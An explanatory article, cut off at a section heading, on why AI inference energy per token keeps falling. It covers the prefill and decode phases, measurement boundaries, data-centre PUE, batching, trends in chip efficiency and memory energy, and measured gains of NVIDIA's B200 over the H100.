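# Why AI inference uses less energy per token each year: chips, software, models and the growth of usage

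## What energy per token means and what determines it

The large language models behind services such as ChatGPT and Gemini run in data centres on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, like NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. They use electricity for training and for inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, so engineers usually measure the efficiency of inference by energy per token, the electricity used for each token of output.

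Energy per token has fallen from year to year because newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of electricity, newer software keeps the chips busier, and newer model designs need less arithmetic per token. Total electricity use can still rise. For example, if energy per token halves while the number of tokens triples, electricity use goes up by half. Economists call the extra use caused by a saving the rebound effect, and they call it the Jevons paradox when the extra use exceeds the saving.

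### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, and the chip stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every prompt token. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model's layers, which uses the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. This key-value cache avoids reprocessing the entire text for each new token, but it takes up more memory as the text grows.

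The chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while its memory speed limits decode. In prefill, a parameter fetched from memory serves many prompt tokens at once, but in decode it serves only one token of each answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, found that in one major group of layers the chip did about 95 arithmetic operations per byte fetched in prefill and about 8 in decode.

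Decode usually takes most of the energy, because it repeats that memory-heavy pass hundreds or thousands of times. Wang and colleagues ran models on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. With the answer fixed at 256 tokens, lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens left the energy at about 440 joules, while each additional answer token added about 1.72 joules. These figures exclude the chip's idle power, so the total energy was higher. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with idle power included. When a small model processed 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens together and wrote 512-token answers, about 90% of the energy was used after the first token. For a one-line reply to a very long document, however, reading the document can take more energy than writing the reply.

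### Units and the basic formula

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in joules. One watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 40-watt bulb left on for five hours uses 200 Wh, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model on a small embedded computer used 943 joules, or 0.262 Wh, to generate one 256-token answer. At that rate, a 50 Wh battery would last for about 191 answers.

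Low power does not imply low energy. A chip that draws 700 watts and finishes in one second uses 700 joules; one that draws 400 watts and needs two seconds uses 800. Energy per token therefore depends on speed as much as on power:

Energy per token = power of the equipment counted × PUE ÷ tokens written per second

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.1, for every 10 kWh its computers use, a data centre uses another 1 kWh for cooling, power conversion and other overhead.

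A hypothetical server that draws 10 kilowatts and generates 20,000 tokens a second across all its users consumes 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5 joules per token. A PUE of 1.1 raises this to 0.55 joules, so a 500-token answer takes 275 joules, or about 0.08 Wh. Operators whose grid connection caps their power often use the inverse, tokens per second per watt, which here is 2 before overhead.

The industry average PUE is 1.52 according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), or 1.36 if larger sites get proportionally more weight. Google reports 1.09 across its own fleet for 2025. Moving the invented server from a site with a PUE of 1.52 to one with a PUE of 1.09 would cut its energy per token by more than a quarter, with no change to the chip or the model. A saving of that size can't be repeated, because PUE cannot go below 1.

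The power in the formula should be what the equipment actually draws. Many estimates instead use the chip's rated maximum, which is easy to look up. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with measured energy and found them nearly always too high, by a factor of up to 4.1.

### The measurement boundary

Energy per token depends on which equipment's electricity is counted. This choice, called the measurement boundary, can change the figure more than a new generation of chips does.

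The energy per token calculated for the same output depends on which equipment is counted. Suppose the accelerators in the example server draw 7 of its 10 kilowatts. Counting only the power measured by the chips' own sensors gives 0.35 joules per token. Adding the ordinary processors, memory and fans gives 0.5, and multiplying by PUE gives 0.55. If the operator also keeps one idle server, drawing 4 kilowatts, on standby for every five that are working, including its share brings the total to about 0.59 joules.

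Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, argued for the widest of these boundaries, which covers active accelerators, the host machine's processor and memory, idle machines held in reserve, and the data centre's overhead. They left out training, the user's device and the external network. Most laboratory work measures only the accelerator. Yang and Armour (2026) did the same in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, and noted that Google's full count is roughly 1.7 times the energy of the active accelerators alone. Measurements of the same model can differ widely because they use different boundaries and load the chips to different degrees. Elsworth and colleagues found two published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, that differed by a factor of six.

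Researchers also differ over which tokens to divide by. *Energy per token* normally means joules per output token, but only some studies include the energy used in prefill, when the model reads the prompt. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives separate figures for each token read and each token written. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) counts only decode, when the model writes the answer. Including prefill in a per-output-token figure makes output tokens look very energy-intensive when prompts are long and answers are short.

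### Where savings can come from

Power divided by speed gives a total but says little about causes. The same energy, before PUE, can also be written as:

Energy per token = work per token ÷ (work per joule at full load × share of that capacity put to use)

For rough calculations, *Position* (2026) adopts the rule of thumb that a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the invented server runs a model with 100 billion parameters, it does 200 billion operations per token. If its chips can do a trillion operations per joule at their peak, each token would take 0.2 joules at full use. The server actually uses 0.5 joules, so it gets only 40% of what the chips could deliver. Some of the other 0.3 joules goes to idle power and some to moving data, which the rule of thumb ignores and which matters a great deal in decode.

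Chip designers affect energy per token through the work a chip does per joule. Specification sheets list this as performance per watt, meaning arithmetic operations per second for each watt drawn, and nearly always give the peak value. Tests that run the same model on successive chips show how much of the peak gain is achieved in use.

The share put to use, or utilisation, depends largely on the serving software, which schedules requests and runs the model on the accelerators. The evidence comes from experiments that change the software or its settings while keeping the chip and model fixed.

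The work per token depends on the model's design. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token, so the rule of thumb should count only those. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion used 3.56 times less energy per token than a conventional 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Quantisation, which stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits, also reduces the energy per token, though it works best on chips with circuits for short numbers. Because a model that does less work may also give worse answers, designs have to be compared at equal quality.

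The gains multiply. If the chips do twice as much work per joule, the share of their capacity in use rises from 40% to 60%, and each token takes half as many operations, the hypothetical server's energy per token falls from 0.5 joules to about 0.08. That is a sixfold fall, though no single change was larger than twofold. A measurement inside a running service captures only the combined effect, so separating the contributions takes further analysis. The factors are also not fully independent. Chung and colleagues point out that if another component, such as the ordinary processor that prepares the inputs, limits a server's speed, a faster GPU will only be idle more of the time.

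### Why sharing a chip saves energy

An accelerator draws power even when it is idle. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) measured 72 watts on an empty NVIDIA H100 and 122 watts once a program had loaded and was waiting for work. The newer B200 drew 182 and 234 watts in the same two states. The size of the waiting model made no measurable difference. A chip holding a 7-billion-parameter model idled within 0.03 watts of one holding a block of empty memory. Most of the extra power came from a default setting that holds the chip's clock at full speed, and one driver option removed nearly all of it.

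A chip serving only one user wastes energy because of that constant draw. The hypothetical server draws 4 kilowatts regardless of load and uses another 0.3 joules for each token it generates.

| Tokens per second | Power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 W | 0.5 J |
| 2,000 | 4,600 W | 2.3 J |
| 200 | 4,060 W | 20.3 J |

At a tenth of the traffic, the server still draws nearly half the power, and each token uses 4.6 times as much energy. Real services have this problem too. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) monitored 756 GPUs at an academic computing centre for 31 days. In long-running jobs that served models to users, the GPUs used 48% of their energy while a program was loaded but almost inactive. A university cluster has quieter periods than a popular chatbot, and when they replayed traffic patterns from commercial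 services, the share ranged from 7% to 65%.

Serving software fills the chip by processing many requests together. The number it handles at once is the batch size, and raising it also reduces memory traffic per token. At each decode step the chip reads the model's parameters once for the whole batch, but every request needs its own key-value cache. Niu and colleagues calculate the bytes read per token as the size of the model divided by the batch size, plus the size of one request's cache. Suppose the model occupies 100 gigabytes and a typical cache 0.4. A request running alone then requires reading 100.4 gigabytes per token. In a batch of 100 the figure is 1.4, and in a batch of 1,000 it is 0.5, of which 0.4 is the request's own cache, which batching doesn't reduce. The caches for 1,000 requests would also need 400 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of a B200. Niu and colleagues built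 an energy formula from these two quantities and the time per token, fitted it separately to each combination of model and hardware, and predicted energy in new conditions to within 3.73% of measurement.

Larger batches cut energy per token three- to fivefold in tests by Chung and colleagues, but they also make each user wait longer between tokens, which limits how large a batch operators can use.

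### Cheaper tokens, costlier requests

Each request uses some energy regardless of the answer's length, mainly to process the prompt. Suppose this fixed amount is 100 joules and each output token adds 0.5 joules. A 10-token answer then uses 105 joules, or 10.5 per token, while a 500-token answer uses 350 joules, or 0.7 per token. The longer answer uses more than three times as much electricity in total, but its energy per token is 15 times lower because the fixed 100 joules are spread over more tokens, not because the system is more efficient.

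Vellaisamy and colleagues measured how energy per token changes with answer length. They ran Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on an NVIDIA H200 with 16 requests at a time and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When answers grew from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, while energy per request rose from about 74 joules to 371. Their linear energy model, a fixed amount plus a constant amount per token, is only approximate, and it missed some measurements of 10-token answers by more than a quarter. It also breaks down for very long answers. With a somewhat larger language model and shorter prompts, energy per token rose from 0.34 joules at 128 tokens to 1.60 at 8,192, probably because each step had to process more preceding text. The tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters and batches of at most 16 requests, so the size of the effect will differ in a large commercial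 service.

On a well-filled chip, longer answers can raise both energy per token and energy per answer. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, on one B200. They tested it on ordinary conversation and on hard science questions with reasoning mode on, which makes the model write out long working before it answers. The average answer was 627 tokens in conversation and 7,035 on the science questions. The longer caches took up more of the chip's memory and cut the largest possible batch from 512 requests to 128, so energy per token roughly doubled, from 0.151 to 0.312 joules. Energy per answer rose 23-fold, from 95 to 2,192 joules.

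For this reason, energy per token needs to be read alongside two other measures. Energy per query is the energy, usually in watt-hours, used to answer one user request of any length. Energy per task is the energy used to finish a whole job, such as fixing a bug in a program, for which an AI agent may call the model dozens of times. At the hypothetical server's 0.55 joules per token, a 500-token answer takes about 0.08 Wh and a job that needs 40 such answers takes about 3 Wh, not counting any extra energy for rereading the growing record of the work at each call.

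## Chip design and specifications: more computation per joule

The longest records of AI hardware efficiency track peak performance per watt, because anyone can calculate it from a chip's specification sheet.

In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026, Spencer and Singh estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade. They used data on NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, from the P100 of 2016 to the B300 of 2025, and on Google's TPUs from the second generation to the seventh. At 30% a year, efficiency doubles every 2.6 years and increases 11-fold over nine years, while at 40% it doubles every 2.1 years and increases 21-fold. The IEA adds that progress has been uneven and is gradually slowing as transistors become harder to shrink.

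The underlying data came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, puts the gain at roughly 40% a year, the top of the IEA's range. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave the same rate, so any slowdown has not yet changed the institute's long-run average. The 2024 analysis rated NVIDIA's H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt and Meta's MTIA chip at 2.1 trillion. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years, a slower gain of about 26% a year. Its speed figures were for 32-bit arithmetic, so they would miss gains that later chips made only with numbers of fewer bits.

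### NVIDIA's account of its own gains

The most detailed published breakdown comes from a vendor, NVIDIA. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a talk to a US National Academies workshop, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, claimed that the inference speed of a single NVIDIA chip rose 5,000-fold over 12 years. Efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the power draw of one chip must have roughly quadrupled. He divided the gain in speed as follows.

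| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon in one package | 2 |

The factors are rounded and multiply to 4,800. The last one adds speed without saving energy, and Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, conceded that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two pieces of silicon as one GPU. A year before the workshop, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gave a thousandfold gain over ten years, the product of factors of 16 for shorter numbers, 12.5 for instructions, 2.5 for transistors and 2 for zeros. The extra fivefold gain in the later version comes from a single new chip, the B200, and nearly all of it from halving the length of the numbers and doubling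 the silicon.

A 1,250-fold gain in 12 years is about 81% a year, twice Epoch AI's rate. Most of the difference comes from shorter number formats. Without the factor of 32 from those formats, NVIDIA's gain is about 39-fold, or 36% a year, which is within the IEA's range.

### Why smaller transistors help less than they did

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. If both halve, the capacitance halves and the squared voltage falls to a quarter, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors then fit into the same area, each can switch twice as fast, and the chip draws no more power than before.

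For decades, designers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, which made efficiency almost a by-product of making chips smaller. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current at low voltages even when they are off, so designers could no longer reduce the voltage in step with the size, and it levelled off near one volt. Koomey later estimated that the doubling time after 2000 was more than two and a half years.

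Shrinking a transistor now saves energy mostly by reducing its capacitance. In Dally's 12 years, NVIDIA's chips went from a "28-nanometre" process to a "4-nanometre" one, nominally a sevenfold shrink. Dally said in the Singapore lecture that the spacing of the metal wires, the dimension he thinks matters, had shrunk slightly less than threefold, and that this had improved performance per watt threefold. Under Dennard's rule, a threefold shrink in every dimension and in voltage would have cut the energy per switch 27-fold.

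The loss of voltage scaling also makes chips hotter, because the number of transistors in a given area has risen faster than the energy each one uses has fallen. Spencer and Singh report that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, partly because manufacturers packed the chips closer together.

### Shorter numbers

A chip multiplies two numbers much as a person does long multiplication, combining every bit of one with every bit of the other and adding up the results. The work therefore grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. It cuts the energy of an addition or a memory transfer only to about half.

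Mark Horowitz of Stanford University gave the standard figures, in picojoules (pJ, or trillionths of a joule), at a 2014 conference. They are for chips made on a 45-nanometre process, and Dally reproduces them.

| Operation (45 nm, 2014) | Energy |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 pJ |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 pJ |
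| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from off-chip memory | 640 pJ |

Going from 32-bit to 8-bit integers makes multiplication about 16 times cheaper, as the square rule predicts.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit chips need other techniques to keep models accurate. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format for the Blackwell generation, gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. Software also chooses where to cut off the range. Most of a model's parameters are close to zero and a few are much larger. If the 16 values stretch to the largest parameter, they are too far apart near zero, where most parameters lie. Clipping the outliers to a smaller maximum makes them less accurate but represents all the other parameters better. According to Dally, the best cut-off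 makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

Shorter numbers also take less memory. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 39 gigabytes at 4.5 bits. A chip without 4-bit circuits has to convert the numbers back to a longer format before multiplying them, so it saves energy on memory traffic but not on arithmetic.

The factor of two from skipping zeros depends even more on the model. Since the A100, NVIDIA's chips have been able to skip half the multiplications when at least two of every four parameters are zero. Ordinary models do not have this pattern, so developers must set the smallest parameters to zero and then retrain the rest to recover the lost accuracy. NVIDIA's specifications often list both a "sparse" speed, which assumes this pattern, and a "dense" speed, which is half as high and applies to any model.

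### Instructions that do more at once

A processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. By Dally's figures, again for a 45-nanometre process, this takes about 30 pJ whatever the instruction does, while the arithmetic in a 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 pJ. To spread that overhead, NVIDIA put more arithmetic into each instruction. In 2017 its Volta chips added an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

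| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Preparation | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Dot product of four pairs | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| 4×4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The energy per operation falls 14-fold from the top row to the bottom, close to the 12.5-fold gain that Dally attributes to instructions. He estimates that the preparation overhead is about 11% in the GPUs NVIDIA was selling in 2026.

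The circuits for these instructions, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, are efficient only for matrix multiplication. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, but some still runs on the chip's ordinary vector units. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for distributed training and inference, estimates that a vector operation on modern GPUs uses about 18 times as much energy as a matrix operation. At that ratio, if 5% of a model's operations ran on the vector units, they would use almost as much energy as the other 95%.

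### The energy of moving data

In Horowitz's 2014 table, reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Newer chips use less energy for both, but reading from memory still takes far more. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) uses figures of 0.1 pJ for an 8-bit multiply-and-add on a 7-nanometre process and 7 pJ for each bit read from ordinary memory, down from 20 pJ per bit in Horowitz's table. Reading one byte from memory then takes 56 pJ, 560 times as much as the arithmetic done with it.

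Most of the energy of a memory access goes into sending signals along wires. In Dally's example of a large on-chip memory spread across the whole chip, reading one 32-bit word takes about 50 pJ. Reading the word out of its own small memory bank uses 5 pJ, and carrying the address there and the data back uses the other 45. Reading from memory off the chip takes roughly ten times as much energy.

Designers can therefore save energy by shortening the distance data travels. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in the same package. Thousands of short connections link the two, while ordinary memory uses far fewer, longer ones. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites a reported 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, the type in the B200. In the paper's model of that figure, opening a row of memory cells takes only 0.18 pJ per bit, and the rest goes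 mostly into moving the bit sideways across the memory chip and down through the stack. In slides from a January panel (Stanford, 2026), Ralph Wittig of AMD Research wrote that data movement can account for up to 90% of HBM's power.

Published estimates of how much more energy off-chip memory uses than on-chip memory differ more than tenfold because they compare different kinds of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a factor of about 100, which fits a comparison of the smallest on-chip memories with ordinary off-chip memory. *TokenJoule* gives 3 to 8 for current GPUs, depending on which on-chip memory is the reference. That range fits a comparison of a GPU's bigger shared memories with HBM.

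*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that reading every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model once, to generate one token, takes 2.24 joules. This assumes 14 gigabytes of 16-bit parameters and low-power memory that uses 20 pJ per bit. Faster arithmetic cannot lower this figure, which the paper treats as a minimum, but more efficient memory, lower precision and batching can. With HBM3e, at 3.44 pJ per bit, the same read takes 0.39 joules. Storing the parameters as 4-bit numbers would cut that to about a quarter, and batching would divide the energy among the requests in the batch.

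### How one token's energy divides

*From Tokens to Watt-hours*, the July 2026 model of inference energy, can be used to estimate the split between computation and memory energy on an actual chip. Its coefficients for the H100, based on benchmark measurements, are 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read from HBM. The HBM figure is more than three times the 3.44 pJ per bit reported for HBM3e, probably because it covers the whole path into the processor as well as the memory stack.

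Take a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, 36 layers and no sharing of keys and values, and assume two operations per parameter for each token. For decode, suppose that 1,000 tokens of text precede the new one. The energy per token, in millijoules, is then:

| Phase | Arithmetic | Parameters | Key-value cache | Arithmetic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1,000-token prompt | 8.3 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 84% |
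| Decode, 64 requests together | 8.3 | 23 | 55 | 10% |
| Decode, one request alone | 8.3 | 1,495 | 55 | 0.5% |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, but the memory reads vary by a factor of a thousand. A chip with better arithmetic therefore saves a lot of energy in prefill, but little in decode unless memory improves too. Many newer models have smaller caches because several parts of each layer share the same keys and values. With a cache a quarter of the size, arithmetic's share of the energy in the 64-request row rises to about 18%. *Sangam* (2025), a simulation of chips that compute inside memory, reports a similar split. With a 7-billion-parameter model, computing and communication together took around 5–20% of the energy, and reading data took the rest.

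The published results of *From Tokens to Watt-hours* attribute a much larger share of energy to arithmetic. The paper estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model uses about 190 joules to read 500 tokens and write 500, with about 100 joules (53%) going to arithmetic. This estimate assumes six operations per parameter for each token, the usual count for training, which also runs the model backwards to adjust its parameters. Inference needs about two. The paper fitted its memory terms to the measured energy left after arithmetic, so with two operations and the same total, the arithmetic share would drop to about 18%. The estimates came within 5–27% of measured energy, but this is a weak test because the measurements came from the same study as the data used for fitting.

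Whatever the operation count, a chip's arithmetic efficiency matters less for longer answers. The key-value cache grows with the answer, so the energy needed to read it rises with roughly the square of the answer's length, while arithmetic energy rises only in proportion to length.

### Old and new chips at the same number format

Data sheets give several speeds for each chip, and the choice of speed can exaggerate the gain from one chip generation to the next several times over. The table illustrates this with NVIDIA's A100 and H100, in trillions of operations per second per watt at full rated power. The A100's figures come from slides that OC ACM, a local chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery, hosts online, and the H100's come from Dally's 2023 slides.

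| Format | A100 (400 W) | H100 (700 W) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 0.78 | 1.43 | 1.8× |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.56 | 2.86 | 1.8× |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.12 | 5.71 | 1.8× |

In every format, the H100 does 1.8 times as much work per joule as the A100. Comparing the A100's first row with the H100's last gives a ratio of 7.3, but the extra factor of four comes from using shorter numbers and skipping zeros, both of which the A100 already supported. The H100 slide also lists 9 trillion operations per second per watt, which is inconsistent with the chip's speed and power.

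The next generation's headline speedup also overstates its gain in energy efficiency. NVIDIA's chart lists the B200 at 20,000 trillion operations per second, five times the H100's 4,000 trillion, but the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 figure is for 8-bit. At 8 bits the B200 performs 10,000 trillion, or 2.5 times as many as the H100, using two pieces of silicon and more power. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post relaying figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the gain in dense 8-bit performance per watt from the H100's generation to Blackwell, the B200's generation, at about 47%, or roughly 1.5 times the work per joule. Together, the 2.5-fold and 47% gains imply that power per chip rose to about 1.7 times its previous level.

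Chips have barely improved at the kinds of arithmetic AI seldom uses, such as 32-bit. In Epoch AI's hardware data, 32-bit speed rises from 67 trillion operations per second for the H200 (2024) to 80 trillion for the Blackwell Ultra (2025). The newer chip very likely draws over a fifth more power, in which case it does less 32-bit work per joule.

### What peak figures leave out

Performance per watt covers arithmetic but not memory. The A100 reads 2 terabytes per second from memory and the H100 reads 3.4, which is 5.0 and 4.9 gigabytes per second for each watt of rated power. Memory speed per watt did not improve, while arithmetic speed per watt rose 1.8 times. In the coefficients of *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, the energy of a 16-bit operation also fell more between the two chips (26%, from 0.70 to 0.52 pJ) than the energy of reading a bit from memory (11%, from 13.11 to 11.68 pJ). Since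 decode is limited by memory speed, its measured efficiency gain could easily be smaller than 1.8 times.

An A100 can do about 156 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Decode needed only about 8 operations per byte in the layers that Wang and colleagues studied on that chip. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle roughly 95% of the time in those layers, while the peak figure is calculated as if they were always busy.

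A chip's specifications also stay fixed while its software improves. Dally said NVIDIA's H100 became 2.5 to 3 times faster on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in six months with no change to the hardware.

Chip figures also leave out the power used by the rest of the data centre. GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to a December 2025 analysis that Epoch AI lists. If a new chip did the same work with half the electricity and nothing else changed, the site would use about 20% less. The actual saving would usually be larger, because fewer or less busy servers also need less cooling and networking.

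The trend follows the best chips of each year, but operators run a mix of old and new ones. The IEA expects hardware gains to reach whole data centres more slowly than software gains, because companies replace chips only when they have the money and can get new ones. High-bandwidth memory was already scarce in early 2026, and Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

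### What may continue the trend

Arithmetic on chips still uses far more energy than physics requires. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (the Landauer limit), some 30 million times less than the 0.1 pJ of an 8-bit multiply-and-add. A multiplication erases many bits, so its minimum is higher, but current chips are still far above it. *More than MACs* (2025) extrapolates from the efficiency of over a hundred accelerators and suggests that within a decade a digital multiplication could take no more energy than one signal between two brain cells.

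The practical obstacles to further gains are voltage, accuracy and the distance data travels. An experimental NVIDIA chip that Dally described reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt with 4-bit numbers, but at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Transistors switch slowly at that voltage, so a product built that way would need much more silicon for the same speed. Number formats also offer less room for improvement, since NVIDIA has already gone from 32 bits to 4. Dally said in Singapore that the next step would be harder, though he expects formats well under four bits. He also said that new manufacturing processes bring diminishing returns. In 2024 he projected another tenfold gain from better number formats, zero-skipping and data movement combined, but this is a vendor's forecast and has no date.

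The savings still to come are more obvious in memory. Samsung's HBM4, the next generation of stacked memory, runs at 0.75 volts, down from 1.1 for HBM3E, according to SemiAnalysis. Because energy scales with the square of voltage, driving the same wires would take less than half the energy. *RPU* models a smaller memory stack, holding only 768 megabytes, that needs 1.45 pJ per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E. Each gigabyte would cost 1.81 times as much, but the paper argues that this is worthwhile for fast inference, where read speed is the limit and much of a larger stack's capacity would go unused.

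Stacking memory directly on top of the processor would shorten the wires further, but Spencer and Singh warn that it concentrates heat and complicates manufacturing. NVIDIA plans stacked chips and custom memory for its later Feynman generation, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026). Light can also replace electrical signals in the links between chips. Switches with built-in optics for connecting racks were entering production in early 2026, and the IEA expects chip-to-chip versions from around 2027 or 2028, though their effect on total energy use is uncertain.

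Google's TPUs do a narrower range of work than GPUs, and the IEA says such specialised chips can beat contemporary GPUs on certain tasks. When Google announced its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in April 2025, it claimed nearly 30 times the power efficiency of its first cloud TPU from 2018. That would be a gain of over 60% a year, well above the IEA's trend, but part of it probably comes from using numbers with fewer bits, since Ironwood's peak rating is for 8-bit arithmetic. AMD also publishes efficiency gains, and DataCenterNews notes that AMD's 2026 result used modelled estimates where performance data were missing.

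NVIDIA's forecasts are the most ambitious. Energy Magazine (June 2026) reported the company's claim of a 45,000-fold gain in inference efficiency since 2016, thousands of times more than the IEA's trend would produce. It also reported that the coming Vera Rubin generation was expected to deliver up to 100 times Blackwell's performance per watt, but did not specify the task or number format. SemiAnalysis figures relayed by gu-log put Rubin's gain over Blackwell at about 83% on dense 8-bit arithmetic.

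## Laboratory tests of the same model on successive chips

Peak figures assume a chip that never waits for data, so researchers measure how much electricity a new chip actually saves by running the same model on it and on an older chip. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, published in January 2026, Chung and colleagues ran 46 models on seven kinds of task, in 1,858 configurations, on NVIDIA's H100 and B200. The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation and the B200 to the next one, Blackwell.

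### The B200 against the H100

Larger batches save energy but slow each user's answer, so Chung and colleagues compared the chips under the same latency limits. For each chip, they tried many batch sizes and numbers of GPUs and chose the configuration that used the least energy while meeting the limit. For language models, the limits were a median of 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds between tokens, which is 20, 10 or 4 tokens a second for each user. They counted only the electricity the GPUs used while the batch was full.

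| Task | B200 used less energy | Median saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 63 of 72 comparisons | 35% | 82% less to 53% more |
| Generating images | 18 of 21 | 15% | 23% less to 4% more |
| Generating video | 11 of 14 | 4% | 8% less to 6% more |

The 82% saving came from Qwen 3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters, answering hard science questions with reasoning on. That saving means 5.6 times as many tokens per joule. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the worst result. In one place the B200 uses 53% more energy than the H100, and in another the H100 uses 53% less than the B200, which would mean the B200 used more than twice as much. The 72 comparisons are not independent, because the same models recur under different latency limits.

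The B200's larger memory lets it serve more language requests at once, but probably helps image and video generators less because they do not build up a key-value cache as they work.

### From a 35% saving to an annual rate

A chip that uses 35% less energy per token produces 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 times as many tokens per joule. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 in March 2024, and a factor of 1.54 over two years is an improvement of about 24% a year. The IEA's trend of 30–40% a year in peak performance per watt would have given a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 over the same period.

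SemiAnalysis figures put Blackwell's advantage over the H100's generation at about 47% in dense 8-bit performance per watt, slightly less than the 54% gain that Chung and colleagues measured. The tests therefore did not necessarily lose part of the peak gain. When both chips use the same number format, this step between generations was smaller than the long-run trend. The close match between the peak and measured gains is partly luck, because decode depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the study lists the B200 with 180 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80.

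The saving could differ from 35% in other setups. The study ran most models in a 16-bit format and some in 8-bit, so the B200's 4-bit circuits probably contributed little to the result. It also excluded the energy used by ordinary processors, fans and cooling. If a faster GPU produces more tokens while that equipment draws about the same power, the saving for the whole server could be somewhat larger than the saving on the chip.

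### Why the newer chip sometimes loses

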